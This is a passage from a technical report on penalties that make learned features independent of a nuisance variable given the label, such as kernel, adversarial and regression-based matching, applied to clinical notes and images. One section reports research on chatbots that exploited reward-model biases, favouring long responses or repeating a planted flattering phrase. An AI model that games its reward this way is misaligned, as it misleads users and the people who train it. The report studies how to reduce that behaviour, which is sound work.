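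For discrete Z, HSIC detects the same differences as MMD but weights them differently. Among notes with the condition in the two-hospital table, the hospitals' shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the weight is 0.0162, compared with 0.125 if the hospitals were balanced. The same mismatch therefore adds about an eighth as much to the penalty. A value of λ that works for MMD may be far too small for HSIC, and a hospital with few notes will barely influence the sum.

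### Matching only some statistics

Cheaper penalties compare a few summary statistics. CORAL, short for "correlation alignment", originally matched only the covariances of the features, and later versions match the means as well. A label-conditional version is

penalty = Σ over labels of ( ‖m(A) − m(B)‖² + ‖C(A) − C(B)‖² )

where m is a hospital's mean feature vector for the label, C is its covariance matrix, and the second term adds up the squared differences between matrix entries. In the example, label 1 contributes 4 + 0, because the variances are equal, and label 0 contributes 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. The penalty thus picks up the difference in spread that the linear kernel missed, and it has no bandwidth to tune. But suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 at hospital A, with equal probability, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 at B. The means and variances agree, yet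 almost any value of the feature reveals the hospital.

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, use an even simpler penalty. If φ(X) is independent of Z given Y, then the average of φ(X) × (Z − E[Z | Y]) is zero. The difference in brackets is the residual, the part of Z that the label doesn't predict. For N notes in a batch, the penalty is

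penalty = ‖ (1/N) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) (zᵢ − z̄(yᵢ)) ‖₁

where z̄(y) is the average of Z among the batch's notes with label y, and the norm adds up absolute values over the features. This is an adaptation. Jiang and Veitch assume that nobody recorded Z, so they apply the formula to two learned functions of X, one intended to be stable across domains and the other to hold whatever varies. With a recorded Z, it can take the place of the second function.

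As Jiang and Veitch point out, a value of zero is necessary for conditional independence but not sufficient. With a binary Z, the formula measures only differences in means, as the linear kernel does, and it can miss even these because it sums over all the labels before taking absolute values. The penalty is 0.25 in the example, but if the label-0 features were 3 and 4 at A and 1 and 2 at B, the reverse of the pattern for label 1, the two labels' contributions would cancel and the penalty would be zero. Taking the norm separately within each label prevents this cancellation and adds almost no computation. The regression-based penalties in the next section extend the idea of a residual to other kinds of variable.

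### A second network that predicts the hospital

The user can also train a second network, the adversary, to predict Z from φ(X) and the label Y, instead of choosing a distance in advance. The encoder, the part of the main network that computes φ(X), learns at the same time to make the adversary fail. The adversary must receive Y as an input, because an adversary that receives only φ(X) pushes the features towards marginal matching, which can reduce accuracy.

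Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train a separate adversary for each label. Let D(z | φ) be the probability that the adversary for label y assigns to hospital z. It tries to maximise

V(y) = Σ over hospitals of E[ log D(z | φ(X)) | Y = y, Z = z ]

and the encoder tries to minimise the same quantity. For a fixed encoder, the best adversary assigns each hospital a probability proportional to how common the features are there:

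D*(z | φ) = p(φ | z, y) / Σ over z′ of p(φ | z′, y)

Putting this back into V(y), with C hospitals, gives

V*(y) = −C log C + C × JSD

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the hospitals' feature distributions for that label. (The Jensen-Shannon distance in the previous section is its square root, with logarithms to base 2.) The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, so against a perfect adversary the encoder minimises a true measure of label-conditional mismatch. If the loss counts every note equally instead of every hospital equally, the encoder minimises the conditional mutual information between φ(X) and Z given Y, which is also zero only under label-conditional independence.

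Li and colleagues found that an adversary for a single label can overfit when that label has few examples, so they added an adversary that covers all labels at once. To keep this adversary from penalising legitimate differences in base rates, they reweight the notes so that every hospital has the same mix of labels. At hospital A in the two-hospital table, a note with the condition gets weight 1/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56 and a note without it gets 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5. A perfect predictor then has the same reweighted distribution at both hospitals.

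A single adversary can also take the label as an input, as in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021). *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways to combine the features with another vector: joining them end to end, or taking their outer product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. When the other vector is a label coded as a single 1 and zeros, the outer product gives each label its own copy of the features. A linear adversary can then learn that a high feature value indicates hospital B among patients with the condition and hospital A among the rest. If the vectors are joined end to end, a linear adversary can't learn this because it has only one weight per feature, shared by all labels, but an adversary with several layers can.

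Long and colleagues had no labels for one of their two data sources, so they conditioned on the classifier's predictions instead of Y, which is weaker. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that when adversaries have unlimited capacity, conditioning on predictions gives no advantage over an ordinary adversary, because the predictions are computed from the features. The proof doesn't apply to true labels, so true labels are the better choice when they are available.

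### Why adversarial training can be unstable

The divergence result assumes that the adversary is at its optimum, but every update to the encoder changes that optimum. In practice the user either alternates updates to the two networks or uses a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features to the adversary unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder. Either way, each network's loss changes as the other network is updated. In a minimal example, one player chooses a to minimise ab and the other chooses b to maximise it. The solution is a = b = 0, but if both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) with each step.

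Training the adversary to its optimum before each encoder update creates a different problem, because the divergence can stay constant as the features move. If the four label-1 notes in the example are the entire distributions, features 1 and 2 occur only at A, and 3 and 4 only at B. A perfect adversary can then always tell A from B, and the divergence is at its maximum, log 2. It is still log 2 if B's features move to 103 and 104, or to 2.1 and 2.2, so the encoder gets no indication of which way to move. The linear-kernel MMD, in contrast, falls steadily as the means approach each other. For label 0, the divergence is also log 2, although the means already agree. Real feature distributions usually overlap somewhat, which makes the problem less severe.

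An adversary's failure to tell two distributions apart is also weak evidence that they match. Long and colleagues note that the distributions may still differ, because the adversary may be too small or too poorly trained to find the difference.

### Choosing between the penalties

For a batch of n notes with d features each, the choices compare as follows:

| Penalty | Cost per batch | Settings besides λ | Dependence it can miss |
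|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, linear kernel | Proportional to nd | None | Everything except differences in means |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Proportional to n²d | Bandwidth | In practice, differences at scales far from the bandwidth |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel for features | Proportional to n²d | Bandwidth | The same, and it gives little weight to small groups |
| Means and covariances | Proportional to nd² | Relative weight of the two terms | Differences in shape |
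| Residual covariance | Proportional to nd | None | Everything except differences in means, and opposite differences that cancel across labels |
| Conditional adversary | Training a second network | Its size, learning rate and number of updates | Whatever the adversary fails to learn |

Penalizing only simple statistics leaves real dependence in trained networks. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) trained an image network to make its features independent of one another. Its adversarial penalty left much less non-linear dependence than a penalty on linear correlations did. A Gaussian kernel can also detect non-linear dependence, without an adversary, and is the more sensible default when cells are well filled.

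The broadest recent comparison is by Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*. They propose a penalty based on conditional distance correlation, which measures dependence through distances between examples instead of kernels. Three of their six datasets have a discrete label and a discrete nuisance variable, so a label-conditional MMD applies. In FairFace, the network predicts the recorded sex of a face, with skin tone as the nuisance variable. In Waterbirds, it predicts the type of bird, with the background as the nuisance variable. The third is the MNLI task with negation words. The scores are balanced accuracy for the images and worst-cell accuracy for MNLI:

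| Method | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| Label-conditional MMD | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.627 |
| Adversary | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.356 |
| Group DRO | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.755 |
| Distance correlation (sDISCO) | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 |

The MMD penalty clearly helped on the images but hardly helped on MNLI, where Veitch and colleagues had found a substantial gain with a larger language model. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the cells with the highest loss and doesn't match distributions, beat it on all three tasks. Kavak and colleagues designed the winning method, but they tried 48 settings for MMD and 36 for their own, so too little tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

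Their adversary, as they describe it, predicts the nuisance variable from the features alone, so it encourages marginal matching. This may partly explain its collapse on MNLI. Its good results on the images are more surprising, since the nuisance variable was strongly correlated with the label there too. Perhaps tuning on unbiased validation data selected settings that only partly matched the features.

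MMD was also slower in these tests, taking about 35 seconds per pass through the data with batches of 64, compared with 22 for the distance-correlation penalty. With batches of 768, it ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The kernel matrix for 768 examples takes only a few megabytes, so the problem is probably this implementation rather than the method itself.

Müller and Berens provide a newer comparison for medical images. The method they call "MMD" splits the features into one part for the disease and another for the nuisance variable, then makes the two parts have the same distribution. This doesn't make them independent, since two variables can have the same distribution and still be copies of each other. When they combined the method with rebalancing on a handwritten-digit task, a simple classifier could recover the nuisance variable from the part meant for the digit with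 98% accuracy. Matching feature distributions within each label is a different method, so these poor results aren't evidence against it.

Their most useful experiment compared an adversary with rebalancing, which draws more often from the rare cells. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex matching the label in 95% of the training data. On test data with the correlation reversed, the AUC was 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.64 with an adversary that didn't receive the label, and 0.84 with rebalancing alone. The adversary took 19 minutes to converge, and rebalancing took 2. Cells that are full enough for a matching penalty are usually full enough to rebalance, so anyone proposing a penalty should first show that it improves on rebalancing. Neither comparison includes an adversary that receives the true label, so its rank among these methods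 is unclear.

### When some values of Z are missing

Records often lack the hospital, Z, for some notes. Goldstein and colleagues prove that if the penalty is computed only on notes with a known hospital, features can match within each label among those notes but not in the full data, or the reverse. The penalty may then accept a shortcut or reject a good predictor.

They propose three corrections to the averages in the MMD. The first divides each note's weight by the estimated probability that its Z is recorded, so notes that resemble those with missing values count more. The second predicts Z from X and Y and replaces each note's hospital with the predicted probability of each hospital. The third combines the two and is correct in large samples if either model is right. All three assume that among notes with the same X and Y, whether Z is missing doesn't depend on its value. The first and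 third also require that every kind of note has some chance of having Z recorded.

In a simulation, test accuracy was 67% without a penalty, 77% with a penalty on the complete records only, and 81% with the combined correction, close to the 80% reached with no missing values. On real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict a long stay, the combined correction had high variance and reached 62%, compared with 64% without a penalty. Filling in the missing values with predictions gave 66%, the same as with no missing values.

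## Computing the penalty for continuous or many-valued variables

The penalties so far compare notes that share a label, but no two notes share a continuous label. Suppose the hospital wants to predict a patient's haemoglobin level from the note, with the patient's age as the nuisance variable. If the laboratory measures the level precisely enough, each value belongs to a single note. The HSIC penalty for each value, with n = 1, is then k₁₁l₁₁ + k₁₁l₁₁ − 2k₁₁l₁₁ = 0 whatever the features are.

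A continuous nuisance variable causes less trouble as long as the label has only a few values, because HSIC can handle it within each label. MMD requires binning it first. The methods below therefore matter most when the label is continuous or has so many values that few notes share one.

### Binning

A crude method divides the range of a variable into bins and treats each bin as one value. The resulting error depends on which variable is binned. Binning the nuisance variable hides any dependence within a bin. If one bin covers ages 60 to 80, the features can distinguish a patient of 61 from one of 79 without any penalty.

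Binning the label penalises legitimate features. Suppose older patients tend to have lower haemoglobin, even among patients in a bin from 10 to 12 grams per decilitre. Then even a perfect predictor's output varies with age inside the bin. If haemoglobin levels are evenly spread over a bin of width w, and average age changes by b years per unit of haemoglobin, the covariance between the perfect predictor's output and age within the bin is b × w²/12. Halving the width cuts this covariance to a quarter but also halves the number of notes per bin. With ten bins for each of two variables, there are 100 cells, so a batch of 256 notes has fewer than three per cell on average.

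The penalty in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes, for each label, the largest difference in average loss between any two nuisance values, so it needs at least one example in every cell. The paper gives a bound of order 1/√n on the error in estimating this penalty, where n is the size of the smallest cell. If finer bins cut that cell to a quarter of its size, the bound doubles.

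Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, measured the trade-off on handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds. They wanted features that identify the digit and ignore the colour, and they grouped the colours into 3 to 20 clusters. In the table, a higher colour error means the features reveal less about the colour.

| Colour clusters | Digit accuracy | Error when predicting colour |
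|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 56.3 |
| 5 | 84.6% | 58.7 |
| 10 | 85.9% | 64.9 |
| 15 | 85.2% | 65.0 |
| 20 | 84.2% | 65.1 |

Increasing the number of clusters from 3 to 10 improved both measures, but increasing it to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and removed almost no further colour information.

### Bins of response length in reward models

Wang and colleagues used bins to keep reward models from favouring long responses. They divided responses by length into 10, 20 or 30 bins and penalised the MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins, which means 435 pairs with 30 bins. They trained the reward models from the language model Llama-3 8B, with five penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot under four settings, which gave 60 combinations of bin count, penalty weight and setting.

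For comparison, they trained 56 chatbots with ordinary reward models, most with an explicit penalty on length. Both the marginal penalty and the version that treats chosen and rejected responses separately outperformed this baseline. Reward models with larger penalty weights ranked shorter responses higher. The plots combine results from different numbers of bins, so they don't show which number worked best.

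The batches were small for so many bins. Each batch held 128 comparisons between two responses, split into 16 per graphics processor. If each processor computed the penalty on its own share, it had 32 responses for up to 30 bins, or about one per bin. The version that separates chosen from rejected responses had half as many in each group. Even over the whole batch, 30 bins would average only eight or nine responses each. In another experiment, on discrimination, Wang and colleagues merged demographic terms into 60 bins "to stabilize training".

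Their strongest evidence for the penalty comes from a binary nuisance variable, which needs no bins. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected one in the other 20%. All 50 of a chatbot's sampled answers contained the phrase for 93% of test prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the version that separates chosen from rejected responses.

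*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a newer approach to reward models, also does not use bins. It splits a response's features into two parts, predicts preferences from one, and uses an adversary to remove information about the reward from the other. Response length is used only afterwards, as one of the attributes for testing the result.

### CIRCE: one regression before training

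Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, propose a label-conditional penalty for continuous variables called CIRCE, short for "conditional independence regression covariance". It starts from a result that Daudin published in 1980. The condition φ(X) ⟂ Z | Y holds exactly when

E[ g(φ(X)) × (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y]) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The difference in brackets is again a residual, now of h(Z, Y) instead of Z.

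Jiang and Veitch's penalty checks only the case g(φ) = φ and h(Z, Y) = Z, so it misses differences in spread and lets opposite differences in different labels cancel. Allowing all functions removes both weaknesses. Squares in g or h detect differences in spread, and an h that equals Z for one label and zero for the others checks that label alone.

An equivalent form of Daudin's condition also subtracts from g its average given Y. This is unnecessary because the residual averages zero at every value of Y, so subtracting a function of Y from g leaves the expectation unchanged. Omitting this step saves a lot of work in training, because the features φ(X) change at every step and their average given Y would have to be estimated again each time. The residual depends only on the relation between Z and Y, which stays the same throughout training.

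Nobody can check every pair of functions one by one, but kernels can cover them all at once. A kernel's similarity score is the dot product of two feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. Write ψ(Z) for the vector that belongs to the kernel on Z. The computation then has three steps:

1. Before training, set aside M notes and predict ψ(Z) from Y by kernel ridge regression. The prediction for a label y is a weighted sum over these notes, μ(y) = Σₘ wₘ(y) ψ(zₘ), with weights w(y) = (K + ρI)⁻¹ k(y). The matrix K holds the similarities between the M labels, k(y) holds their similarities to y, and ρ controls the amount of smoothing. Cross-validation chooses ρ and the bandwidth.
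2. For each note in a training batch, take the residual rᵢ = ψ(zᵢ) − μ(yᵢ). Only the dot products cᵢⱼ = rᵢ · rⱼ matter, and these need nothing but kernel values.
3. For a batch of B notes, compute the penalty:

CIRCE = 1/(B(B − 1)) × Σᵢⱼ k(φᵢ, φⱼ) × k(yᵢ, yⱼ) × cᵢⱼ

The penalty is large when notes with similar labels and similar features also have similar residuals. With Gaussian kernels, its true value is zero exactly when label-conditional independence holds.

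The kernel on Y prevents the cancellation in the previous section's example. For label 1, the features were 1 and 2 at hospital A and 3 and 4 at hospital B, and for label 0 they were the reverse. The residuals of Z are −0.5 at A and 0.5 at B, so the products of feature and residual sum to 2 for label 1 and −2 for label 0, which cancel in Jiang and Veitch's penalty. With linear kernels on the features and Z, and a label kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, CIRCE squares each label's sum before adding them, which gives (2² + 2²)/(8 × 7) ≈ 0.14.

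### Why the offline step suits small batches

Pogodin and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at the rate

1/√B + 1/M^((β − 1)/(2(β + p)))

where β, between 1 and 2, measures how smoothly the distribution of Z changes with Y, and p, between 0 and 1, depends on the kernel and the distribution of Y. In the best case, with β = 2 and p close to 0, this is 1/√B + 1/M^¼. Halving the second term then takes 16 times as many notes, which would be hopeless within a batch. It is affordable when the regression runs once, on thousands of notes, before training starts. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) also describes this kind of regression as the main challenge in evaluating CIRCE and a related measure.

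Like the biased MMD estimate, the sum in step 3 includes self-pairs, which add a bias of order 1/B unless the user leaves them out. Pogodin and colleagues also tried centring the feature kernel within each batch, which made training more stable on photographs of faces. They say centring helps because errors in the regression leave residuals that don't quite average zero.

### Two alternatives that regress in every batch

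The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) applies the idea of HSIC at each value of Y. It compares the joint distribution of the features φ(X) and the nuisance variable Z given Y with the distribution they would have if they were independent given Y. This takes three regressions on Y, one for φ(X), one for Z and one for the two together. Two of these involve φ(X), so they must be rerun on every batch, using only that batch's notes. Quinzan and colleagues used HSCIC as a training penalty in 2022.

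The generalised covariance measure, or GCM, is simpler. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, designed it as a statistical test, after proving that no useful test exists for a continuous conditioning variable without further assumptions. For a single feature, regress φ(X) on Y and Z on Y, and call the residuals eᵢ and rᵢ. The statistic for n notes is

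T = √n × mean(eᵢrᵢ) / sd(eᵢrᵢ)

With several features or nuisance variables, the GCM is the largest absolute value of T over all feature-nuisance pairs. Using it as a penalty still requires regressing φ(X) on Y in every batch.

The GCM measures only covariance, so it misses some non-linear dependence. Suppose the residual of Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the feature is its square. The average product of the two is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, so the GCM does not detect the dependence, even though the residual is zero exactly when the feature is zero.

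*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, though its penalty concerns marginal independence. The network describes a cell by two sets of features, one for known properties such as tissue and one for everything else, including the donor. The penalty keeps the two sets independent, so that changing the tissue should predict how the same donor's cell would look elsewhere in the body. Each prediction's score is its distance from that donor's real cells divided by the distance for a generic population, so a score below 1 means the prediction captures something about the donor.

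In one simulation, changing the tissue shifted every donor's gene expression by the same amount, and a covariance penalty scored between 0.06 and 0.09 on donors outside the training data. In the other, changing the tissue tripled the strength of each donor's own pattern, which changes the variance but not the mean, and the score was between 1.09 and 1.30 at all three penalty weights. Adding a normalised HSIC penalty lowered the second score to 0.15 at the lowest weight. But at the highest weight the combined penalty scored above 2 in both simulations, so λ still needs tuning even with a more sensitive penalty.

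### How CIRCE performed

Pogodin and colleagues first compared the three penalties on simulated data with one-dimensional variables. Here the network predicts a separate target, and the penalty makes its predictions independent of Z given Y. Sensitivity is the variance of a prediction when Z changes and everything else stays fixed.

| Penalty | Case 1: error | Case 1: sensitivity | Case 2: error | Case 2: sensitivity |
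|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.26 |
| GCM | 0.198 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties nearly eliminate the sensitivity and give almost identical errors. The errors rise because Z affects the target in these simulations. They are also a reason for caution about the second case. Because the data have unit variance, a constant prediction would have an error of about 1, and the networks may have become invariant largely by making nearly constant predictions.

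The methods differed more when the variables had 2, 5, 10 or 20 dimensions. With a high-dimensional Z, CIRCE and HSCIC offered similar trade-offs between error and sensitivity, while GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. With a high-dimensional Y, HSCIC got worse as the number of dimensions grew and failed completely at 20. GCM still worked but again lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

The next test used dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes. The label was the shape's vertical position, and the nuisance variable was linked to its horizontal position. Random vertical shifts made the horizontal position a more precise guide to the label in training, but the link was removed in the test data. When the link was linear, GCM did well, CIRCE matched it at high penalty weights, and both beat HSCIC. When the horizontal position instead depended on the square of the recorded nuisance variable,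 as in the example with −1, 0 and 1, CIRCE did best, followed by HSCIC, and GCM did poorly.

The last test used Extended Yale-B, a set of photographs of 28 people under varying light. The network predicted the camera pose, and the direction of the light was the nuisance variable. The offline regression used 1,267 photographs, and each training batch held 256. CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC when each used its best penalty weight, and GCM was numerically unstable. Finding the best weight requires data without the association found in the training data, which a hospital may not have.

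CIRCE is the best supported of the three for a continuous label, especially one with many dimensions. But its inventors ran these tests and constructed the associations in the image data. Its advantage was smallest on photographs, the most realistic data.

### Weighting examples by similarity

Tsai and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of an image and different features to different images. To make the network ignore a variable such as background colour, training can compare each image only with others of the same colour, so that colour doesn't help tell them apart. This isn't a matching penalty, but it has the same shortage of examples when no two images have exactly the same colour.

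Their solution is to use every image in the batch and weight each one by similarity. The weights are (K + ρI)⁻¹K, where K holds the similarities between values of the conditioning variable. This is the same form as the weights in CIRCE's regression. If the variable is age and the image shows someone aged 80, images of people aged 70 to 90 get the highest weights.

Tsai and colleagues compared the kernel-weighted method with clustering as examples per cluster became scarce. They used photographs of shoes with descriptive attributes, and aimed to bring the attributes into the features rather than remove them. The clustered method got worse as the average cluster shrank. The kernel-weighted method was more accurate at every cluster size, and it stayed stable largely because it doesn't use the clusters.

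Kernel weights gave the largest gain on a dataset of birds with 312 attributes, where each combination of attributes had 1.001 images on average. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with the best number of clusters to 29.9% with kernel weights. On the coloured digits, where ten clusters worked well, kernel weights hardly helped, raising accuracy from 85.9% to 86.4% and lowering the colour error from 64.9 to 64.7. Binning can therefore be good enough for a variable with few dimensions, if the user can try several numbers of bins.

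Kernel weights also need tuning. With a Gaussian kernel on the bird attributes, accuracy was about 32% when σ² was 100 or 500, 24.4% when it was 1,000, and 3.0% when it was 1, a bandwidth so narrow that hardly any two images count as similar.

### When nearby values don't behave alike

All of these methods assume that nearby values of a variable behave alike. Binning assumes this within each bin, while CIRCE, HSCIC and GCM assume that what they predict from Y changes smoothly with Y. Suppose Y is haemoglobin, the nuisance variable is the ward, and a hospital transfers every patient with haemoglobin below 7 to another ward. The regression will blur the jump at 7, so the residuals near 7 will still depend on the label, and the penalty will discourage features that predict the label correctly.

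The assumption becomes much more demanding as the label gains dimensions. Shah and Peters's guarantees for the GCM require at least one of the two regression functions to have smoothness of order d/2 or more, where d is the number of conditioning dimensions. (A function with a continuous first derivative has order 1, one with a continuous second derivative has order 2, and so on.) One dimension requires order ½, which most plausible relations satisfy, but twenty dimensions require order 10 unless the relation has a simpler structure that the regression can use.

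For age, length and angle, the assumption is usually reasonable, but the user has to decide what "nearby" means. Texts of 20 and 40 words differ more in practice than texts of 1,020 and 1,040, so a kernel on the logarithm of length may work better. A kernel on angles should treat 359° and 1° as close.

Patient numbers have no such structure. Patients 1041 and 1042 needn't have anything in common, so the natural kernel gives 1 for the same patient and 0 for different ones. If every patient has one note, K is the identity matrix. The weights (K + ρI)⁻¹K are then 1/(1 + ρ) for the note itself, or 0.5 when ρ = 1, and 0 for all others. By comparison, if the conditioning variable is age and the kernel gives two patients aged 79 and 81 a similarity of 0.9, each note gets a weight of 0.37 for itself and 0.28 for the other with the same ρ.

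In CIRCE, the patient number would normally be the nuisance variable. The similarity in Z between any two different notes is then zero, both in the batch and among the notes set aside for the regression. For any two different notes, cᵢⱼ depends only on their labels, so the penalty can't respond to a link between the features and the patient. (HSIC has a related problem, which the section on small cells covers.)

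The same is true of caregivers with one note each. Describing them by specialty or years of experience would make some more similar than others, but the penalty would then address only the style differences that correlate with those attributes.

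## Groups that contain only one label

A label-conditional penalty can also fail when there are only a few groups with thousands of notes in each. Suppose hospital A treats only patients with the condition and hospital B only patients without it. Each label then occurs at only one hospital, so there are no feature distributions to match within a label, and the penalty is zero whatever features the network computes.

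With more hospitals, the penalty compares some distributions but still doesn't penalise the shortcut. Suppose A and B treat only patients with the condition, and C and D only patients without it. The hospital now determines the label, so Y = g(Z), with g(A) = g(B) = 1 and g(C) = g(D) = 0. A network that recognises the four house styles can compute the shortcut φ = g(Z). This feature is always 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the others. Because it is constant within each label, φ ⟂ Z | Y holds exactly. Every MMD between hospitals with the same label is therefore zero, and so are HSIC and CIRCE. The penalty discourages features that distinguish A from B, but the network can recognise all four styles in its early layers and merge them into two values when it computes φ.

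Raising λ doesn't help, because the shortcut's penalty is zero. A rule that uses clinical content and is right 85% of the time at every hospital also has a penalty of zero, but its prediction loss is higher, so the shortcut has the lower total loss at every λ.

Collecting more notes from the same four hospitals does not help either. Even a content rule that was always right would give the same output as the shortcut on every training note. The values of φ, Y and Z would then be identical under both rules, and so would any penalty computed from them. This includes penalties for the calibration condition, Y ⟂ Z | φ(X), which the shortcut satisfies because φ determines Y. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove a more general result for methods that enforce this condition. If some function of the spurious features predicts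 the label equally well in every group, the best predictor that meets the condition will use it. Separating the two rules requires outside information, such as notes from a hospital that treats both kinds of patient, or knowledge of which words reflect style.

### Which shortcuts can pass

Most real tables have some groups with one label and some with several. Let the label Y and the hospital Z be discrete, and let h(Z) be a shortcut that depends on the note only through the hospital. The shortcut passes, meaning that h(Z) ⟂ Z | Y, exactly when, for each label, h has the same value at every hospital where that label occurs.

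To prove this, suppose hospitals z and z′ both have notes with label y. The shortcut equals h(z) on all of these notes at the first hospital and h(z′) on all of them at the second. Independence requires the two distributions to be the same, so h(z) = h(z′). We call this common value c(y). Conversely, if h equals c(y) at every hospital where y occurs, then h(Z) is constant given Y = y and therefore independent of Z.

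So two labels that appear at the same hospital must have the same value of c. If hospital z has notes with labels y and y′, then c(y) = h(z) = c(y′).

A graph can show which labels a shortcut can separate. It has a node for each label and each hospital, and it links a label to a hospital if at least one note has both. If a shortcut passes, its value can't change along a link, so it is the same throughout a connected component, a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. The shortcut can therefore separate two labels only if they are in different components. If every hospital has only one label, each label is in its own component, and the shortcut can separate them all.

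The same argument applies to a network that recognises hospitals imperfectly. If φ contains no information about the label beyond what the hospital provides, then P(φ | y, z) = P(φ | z). Label-conditional matching requires P(φ | y, z) = P(φ | y). Together these give P(φ | z) = P(φ | y) for every linked pair, so φ has the same distribution throughout a component. The argument doesn't apply to features that combine style with clinical content, which cause a separate problem described below.

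### Four hospitals and three conditions

Suppose the label is now one of three conditions, and four hospitals supply 12,000 notes:

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hospital C | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Hospital D | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

Pneumonia links A to B, and heart failure links B to C, so these three hospitals and two conditions form one component. Hospital D and asthma form another. A shortcut that passes must have the same value at A, B and C, but it can have any value at D.

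Without a penalty, the best rule that uses only the hospital predicts pneumonia at A and B, heart failure at C and asthma at D. It is right on 11,000 notes, or 92%. The best such rule that incurs no penalty predicts asthma at D and pneumonia everywhere else, which is right on 8,000 notes, or 67%. The penalty therefore prevents the network from using style alone to tell pneumonia from heart failure, but not from recognising asthma by hospital D's style.

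### A single connecting note

If hospital A records one patient with asthma, the graph becomes connected. In principle, a shortcut based on the hospital alone must then be constant, and therefore useless, to satisfy the matching condition, but a single note has very little influence in practice.

A feature that is 1 at hospital D and 0 elsewhere gives a squared MMD between A and D of 2, the maximum under the simple kernel that scores 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. HSIC multiplies this by 2 p(A)² p(D)². Only one of the 3,001 asthma notes, the connecting note, comes from A, so the result is about 0.0000004, compared with 0.25 if A and D had equal shares. MMD doesn't shrink the penalty this way, but only about one in 190 random batches of 64 notes includes the connecting note, and the unbiased estimate needs at least two notes per cell, so it can't be computed here.

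The network can also keep the rule for hospital D and memorise the connecting note as an exception. The feature is then 1 for every asthma note, and the penalty returns to zero. The proof doesn't rule out this feature, because it depends on more than the hospital. And if the link comes from a coding error, the penalty would push the network to match D's asthma patients to someone who doesn't have asthma.

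It is therefore worth measuring how strongly a graph is connected. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) deals with a similar problem in economics, where estimating each teacher's effect depends on how well the teacher is connected to the rest of the network. The paper's main measure is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, which is small when removing a few links would split the graph. In one dataset on teachers, the graph was too weakly connected for the theory to support large-sample arguments.

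Each hospital and each label can be given a number, chosen so that a note's hospital number and label number correlate as strongly as possible across notes. If the graph is connected and each link is weighted by its number of notes, this eigenvalue is 1 minus that correlation. In the two-hospital table at the start of the report, the correlation is 0.8, so the eigenvalue is 0.2. In the four-hospital table with one connecting note, the eigenvalue is below 0.0003. No known threshold separates safe from unsafe values for a neural network, but a value this close to zero means that the penalty depends on a few notes.

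### Overlap and the worst case

Veitch and colleagues use overlap, the condition that every nuisance value occurs with more than one label, to study when ignoring style is the best policy. Their Theorem 4.4 considers all test distributions with the same causal structure and label frequencies as the training data, but with different confounding or selection. If overlap holds, the association is purely spurious, and the conditions of an earlier theorem are met, the best counterfactually invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss over these distributions.

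The proof shows why overlap matters. Suppose a predictor uses style and beats the invariant predictor on the training distribution. It must then do better on some combinations of hospital and label. With two labels, it does worse when the hospital is the same but the label is flipped. Overlap guarantees that these flipped combinations occur, so selecting them gives a test distribution on which using style is harmful. If hospital A has only patients with the condition, there are no patients without it to select. The rule "hospital A means the condition" is then right in every distribution that selection from the training data can produce, although it could fail if A opens a new ward that admits patients without the condition.

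The graph can therefore be connected even when overlap fails. With two labels, one mixed hospital is enough to connect the graph, but overlap requires every hospital to be mixed. If hospital A is mixed and hospital B has only patients with the condition, the penalty can detect a rule based on style alone, but Theorem 4.4 doesn't guarantee that ignoring style is best.

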